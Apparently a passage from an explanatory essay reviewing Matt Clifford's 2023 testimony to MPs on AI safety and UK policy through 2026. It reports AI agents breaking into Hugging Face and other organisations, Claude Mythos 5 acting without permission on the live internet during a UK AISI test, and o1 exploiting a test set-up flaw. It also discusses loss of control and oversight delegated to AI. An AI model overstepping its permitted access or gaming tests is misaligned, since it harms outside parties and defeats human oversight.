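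Hugging Face did better and locked the agents out on 13 July. But this was a weak test, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped early on 12 July. METR could not establish why, though it suspected an outside process had ended their runs. OpenAI also set the dates METR could examine, and OpenAI's own systems remained under attack after that period ended.

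The agents had not achieved autonomous replication, because they depended on OpenAI's computers and disappeared when their run ended. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's tests also didn't give any agent control of a military or financial system. These incidents show that AI systems can break in, but not that they could keep control against determined opposition.

Countermeasures also depend on people noticing that something is wrong. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it.

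### Handing over decisions in 2026

Nobody had put these agents in charge of anything important, so only the investigations of the incidents are relevant to the paper's other route to loss of control. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. In both cases there was too much for people to read, so they gave part of the job of overseeing AI to AI. This is a small example, but it fits the paper's description better than the medical algorithms do.

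On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also criticised Clifford's plan to work for Anthropic while chairing ARIA. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI. That conclusion makes the discussion paper's choice of "overarching risk" seem a little less odd.

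On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

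This is an official judgement about a trend rather than another incident. It mainly concerns handing decisions over to AI, since a company that lets AI build its next model gives up some control over what that model will be like. It also concerns countermeasures, because the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The passages that Burnham and the newspaper quoted do not address whether AI systems are disposed to reduce human control. Burnham also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently carried out with AI tools, but that is an example of misuse unless the AI was acting by itself.

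The government has hardened its position since 2023, when it discussed loss of control in a paper it said was not policy. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on. The first is that AI does what people want, and that they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This explains what keeping control means more clearly than the summit introduction did.

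## The November 2023 evidence to MPs: present harms and speculative dangers

On 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended, Clifford answered questions from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee alongside Emran Mian, a director general at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Mian was there to explain the government's policy on regulation and got most of the hard questions, but his answers are not evidence of what Clifford thought.

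### Two questions about safety

Greg Clark, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, began by asking what "safety" meant. Clifford reduced it to two questions. The first was what powerful AI systems can do, who has access to those capabilities and how far to limit that access. The second was how far a system's actions "align with the intentions of the user".

The question about access is about misuse. Clifford tied the question about intentions to the danger of giving AI systems control of more and more of society and the economy. But a model that does what its user intends is not always safe, because the user may be a terrorist. A society could also hand over too many decisions even to systems that follow every instruction.

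The question about intentions is still useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without permission on the live internet. The user was the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that checks whether models are safe, and it had asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

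### The argument for acting early

Clifford argued for holding the summit in 2023, at a moment he called "the calm before the storm". He expected developers to spend $600 million to $6 billion on the models of 2024, 10 to 100 times the rumoured $60 million for GPT-4. More investment generally produced more capable systems, but neither governments nor developers could predict what a new model would be able to do, particularly in a specialised field. By default, a very wide range of people would be able to use it.

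CNAS (2023), an American think tank, had already made this argument in July, when it said that frontier models needed their own rules partly because they "develop new capabilities in an unpredictable way".

The spending was partly rumoured and partly forecast, and the danger was inferred from it. A model whose abilities nobody can predict may turn out to be harmless, so unpredictability is a good reason to test a model before release, especially if the developer plans to let anyone download it, but a poor reason to ban it. Clifford was mainly asking for tests. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a think tank commentary, notes that unpredictable development is hard to measure and that the delegates seemed fairly relaxed about managing it through testing.

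The models of 2024 did not fit the forecast very well. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, far less than ten times what GPT-4 cost.

The larger surprise came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with a new method to reason at length before answering. It was far better than earlier models at mathematics and science. OpenAI judged that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable novices to make one. In one hacking test, the target failed to start, so o1 exploited a mistake in the test's set-up to get the answer, a small, harmless forerunner of the break-ins of 2026.

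There was no catastrophe that year. Clifford misjudged how quickly the money would arrive, but he was right that people would not know in advance what the next models could do.

### How Clifford weighed the dangers

Clifford told the MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether anyone could use one to plan a biological attack from start to finish. This was much milder than his June remark about recipes for bioweapons, but the two are compatible because a recipe is only part of an attack.

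He also rejected the "long-term/short-term dichotomy", saying that 12 months is a long time in AI and the next models were not far off. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away. It doesn't answer the critics who objected that the dangers were uncertain, because a harm that may arrive next year is still more speculative than one already happening.

When Clark asked whether bias was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was. He grouped it with misinformation and election interference as an old problem that AI makes worse. Later in the hearing he acknowledged that countries disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects belonged under safety. His answer had little practical effect, because the testing agreement companies had just accepted covered only extreme risks to national security, and a model that gave worse advice to poor people could pass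 every test it required.

Clifford was more cautious about human-level AI than the June headlines. He did not expect it "next year or the year after", but said that very intelligent people at the forefront of the field thought it "totally possible" within the decade, and that it would be a shock to "our entire way of thinking about life". As he had expected, no system matched people in every domain by the end of 2025.

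The other half looks more plausible than it did. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to MPs from Anthropic's UK head, broadly accepts METR's finding that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Clifford's statement to the MPs that the limits of AI systems were "falling away at an extraordinary pace" was reasonable, though fast progress on well-specified tasks is not the same as human-level ability at everything.

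The MP Stephen Metcalfe also asked about sentience. Clifford thought it extremely unlikely, and irrelevant. He said someone killed by a robot would not care whether it was sentient, and neither would someone whose job application a machine had treated unfairly because of discrimination. He is right about harm to people, but nobody raised the separate question of whether people could harm a sentient machine.

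### The case that the summit neglected present harms

By the time of the hearing, critics had been objecting to the summit's priorities for weeks. On 30 October, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They wrote that AI was already harming people, for example when an algorithm fired them or rated them lower for a loan because of their postcode, and that the summit had marginalised the people most affected.

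Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. CSIS quotes her asking, about an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups in London met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley Park.

A week before the summit, Francine Bennett, the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told a panel at Chatham House that the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow". She accepted that frontier models were part of the problem, but worried that governments would neglect simpler jobs, such as giving regulators the capacity to deal with algorithms already in use. She thought she and Yoshua Bengio, who had just set out the frontier risks, would want many of the same outcomes.

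Clark questioned Mian about these simpler jobs. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, had come the day before and contained no AI bill. Mian explained that regulators had not yet shown they lacked the powers they needed. But when Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, Mian did not know. Clark also pointed out that a voluntary scheme for public bodies to disclose their algorithms had produced only six reports in more than a year. He said it would be a "most bizarre remarkable coincidence" if no regulator's powers needed changing. Mian replied that the law had changed, and gave the new Online Safety Act as an example.

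Clifford joined this argument only once. He said that outside frontier AI, the impact of AI was "one of scale rather than one of kind". People could already fake a photograph of Clark, he said, and AI only made it easier, so regulators would need more staff and skills rather than new powers. Clark replied that this was worth checking rather than assuming. Clark had the stronger argument, and the government later agreed to check for gaps in regulators' powers. But Clifford also had a point about capacity. In the committee's later report, as quoted by Professional Security, MPs still worried that regulators were "under-resourced compared to the finance that major developers can command".

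### The replies

Mian told the committee that the split between groups concerned with present risks and those concerned with existential risks was "massively oversold". He said that civil society organisations had attended the summit. Many other such organisations had not been able to attend.

The government's papers were inconsistent about the summit's scope. The September introduction left discrimination and job losses to other forums, but *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, listed societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

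Clifford replied with a concrete example. At one of the summit's roundtables, he said, the new AI Safety Institute had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues in the user's words suggested that the user was working class. This is good evidence against a sharp division between frontier risks and present harms, because a model that is unfair now can become dangerous after a few more improvements.

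It was only a demonstration, though, and Clifford did not say how large or consistent the effect was. Mian told the MPs that much of the institute's early work had not been peer reviewed. Testing frontier models also could not help with Harris's example, because it will not find a fault in an ordinary insurance algorithm. The critics were right that the summit did very little about narrow systems like that.

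The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) mostly supported the critics. According to SCL's summary, the peers found fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract from more immediate problems. But the peers could not rule out catastrophe, and they wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which went further than the voluntary agreement Clifford was defending. Someone who thinks the summit had its priorities wrong could still support those tests.

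### Regulatory capture

The MP Katherine Fletcher worried that safety rules could become so expensive that only the big developers would survive. Clifford agreed that this was "a huge risk". He said safety work should happen "at the model layer". The developer of a powerful model would then pay for the testing, and a small firm building a product on the model could rely on the result. This was why he said that "unusually powerful" systems should face "unusual scrutiny".

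Clifford's answer to Fletcher was good, but the boundary was less clear than he suggested. He told her that seven very large corporations were giving access to their models, but he had told Clark that nine companies had signed up, including Mistral, "a relatively new French company".

Clifford's answer about small firms does not address a different kind of capture that concerned many critics. They suspected that powerful companies had co-opted AI safety, and that talk of future catastrophes drew attention away from the products these companies were already selling.

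On the other hand, Clifford said that private firms did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, though he praised OpenAI for spending six months testing GPT-4. He also expected commercial pressure to make firms release their next models early. These are arguments for involving the state, and an industry would be unlikely to plant them.

### Whether companies kept the testing agreement

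Under the agreement, nine companies would let the governments of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford explained that testers needed the same form of access the public would get, which for a chatbot meant using the chatbot. The UK had not asked for the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. The companies would also not train later models on the testers' questions, so that those models would not learn anything dangerous from the tests.

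Clifford said China was not included because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. That reasoning is less convincing now. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that Chinese developers were increasingly producing models that anyone can download, and that the models' low cost would probably speed up their adoption worldwide.

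Western companies were slow to give the institute access to models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet done so. Later that year the institute tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before they came out, and early access became fairly normal.

The pre-release testing arrangement broke down in September 2026. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Politico's report about early 2024. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back until US officials had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.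 An American official explained why: "Because they’re American companies". The request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Clifford had conceded in 2023 that the companies could withdraw. The pressure came instead from the US government, which had been a party to the agreement. The White House soon backed down, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on "someone else’s technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

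No law guarantees access to the companies' models. Labour had said it would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, but they were still voluntary when the campaign group ControlAI wrote a briefing calling for a statutory regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in the UK's rules. Narayan (2026) had told its chair, Liam Byrne, only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

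Companies also decide how far voluntary scrutiny goes. On 4 December 2026, White refused to give MPs the unredacted version of METR's report, because the redacted passages could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is reasonable, because a committee can read a document without publishing it.

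### The dispute over Anthropic and ARIA

Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 revived the suspicion of capture. He became managing director of international affairs, leading the company's work with governments outside North America, and at first planned to remain chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, whose committee had questioned him in 2023, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in her House of Commons letter to the AI minister. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

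According to Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, Anthropic replied that Clifford would recuse himself from anything involving the company and that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this. ARIA's executives handled purchasing, not its chair. McDonald later confirmed that officials learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August.

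Clifford said he took the Anthropic job because decisions about AI "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and Anthropic took this seriously, according to The Stack. When he gave up the ARIA chair, he said he did not want the new role to become "a distraction" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The Next Web points out that the facts fit both accounts and that nobody has alleged he did anything improper.

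The officials' safeguards may well have been adequate, but it was a mistake to think they would satisfy the public. A chair who has to leave the room whenever the discussion turns to a major AI company is not much use to an agency that funds a lot of AI research.

None of this settles whether Clifford was right in 2023. He took the job almost three years after the hearing, and anyone can check his main claims against what the models later did. Some of his arguments were also inconvenient for his future employer, such as his insistence that AI companies could not adequately test their own models for threats to national security. The job gives more reason for caution about claims that rest on his judgement of the companies, such as his assurance to MPs that they had entered the testing agreement "in good faith". Even for those claims, his investments in AI start-ups were a more relevant interest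 at the time, and the committee knew about them.
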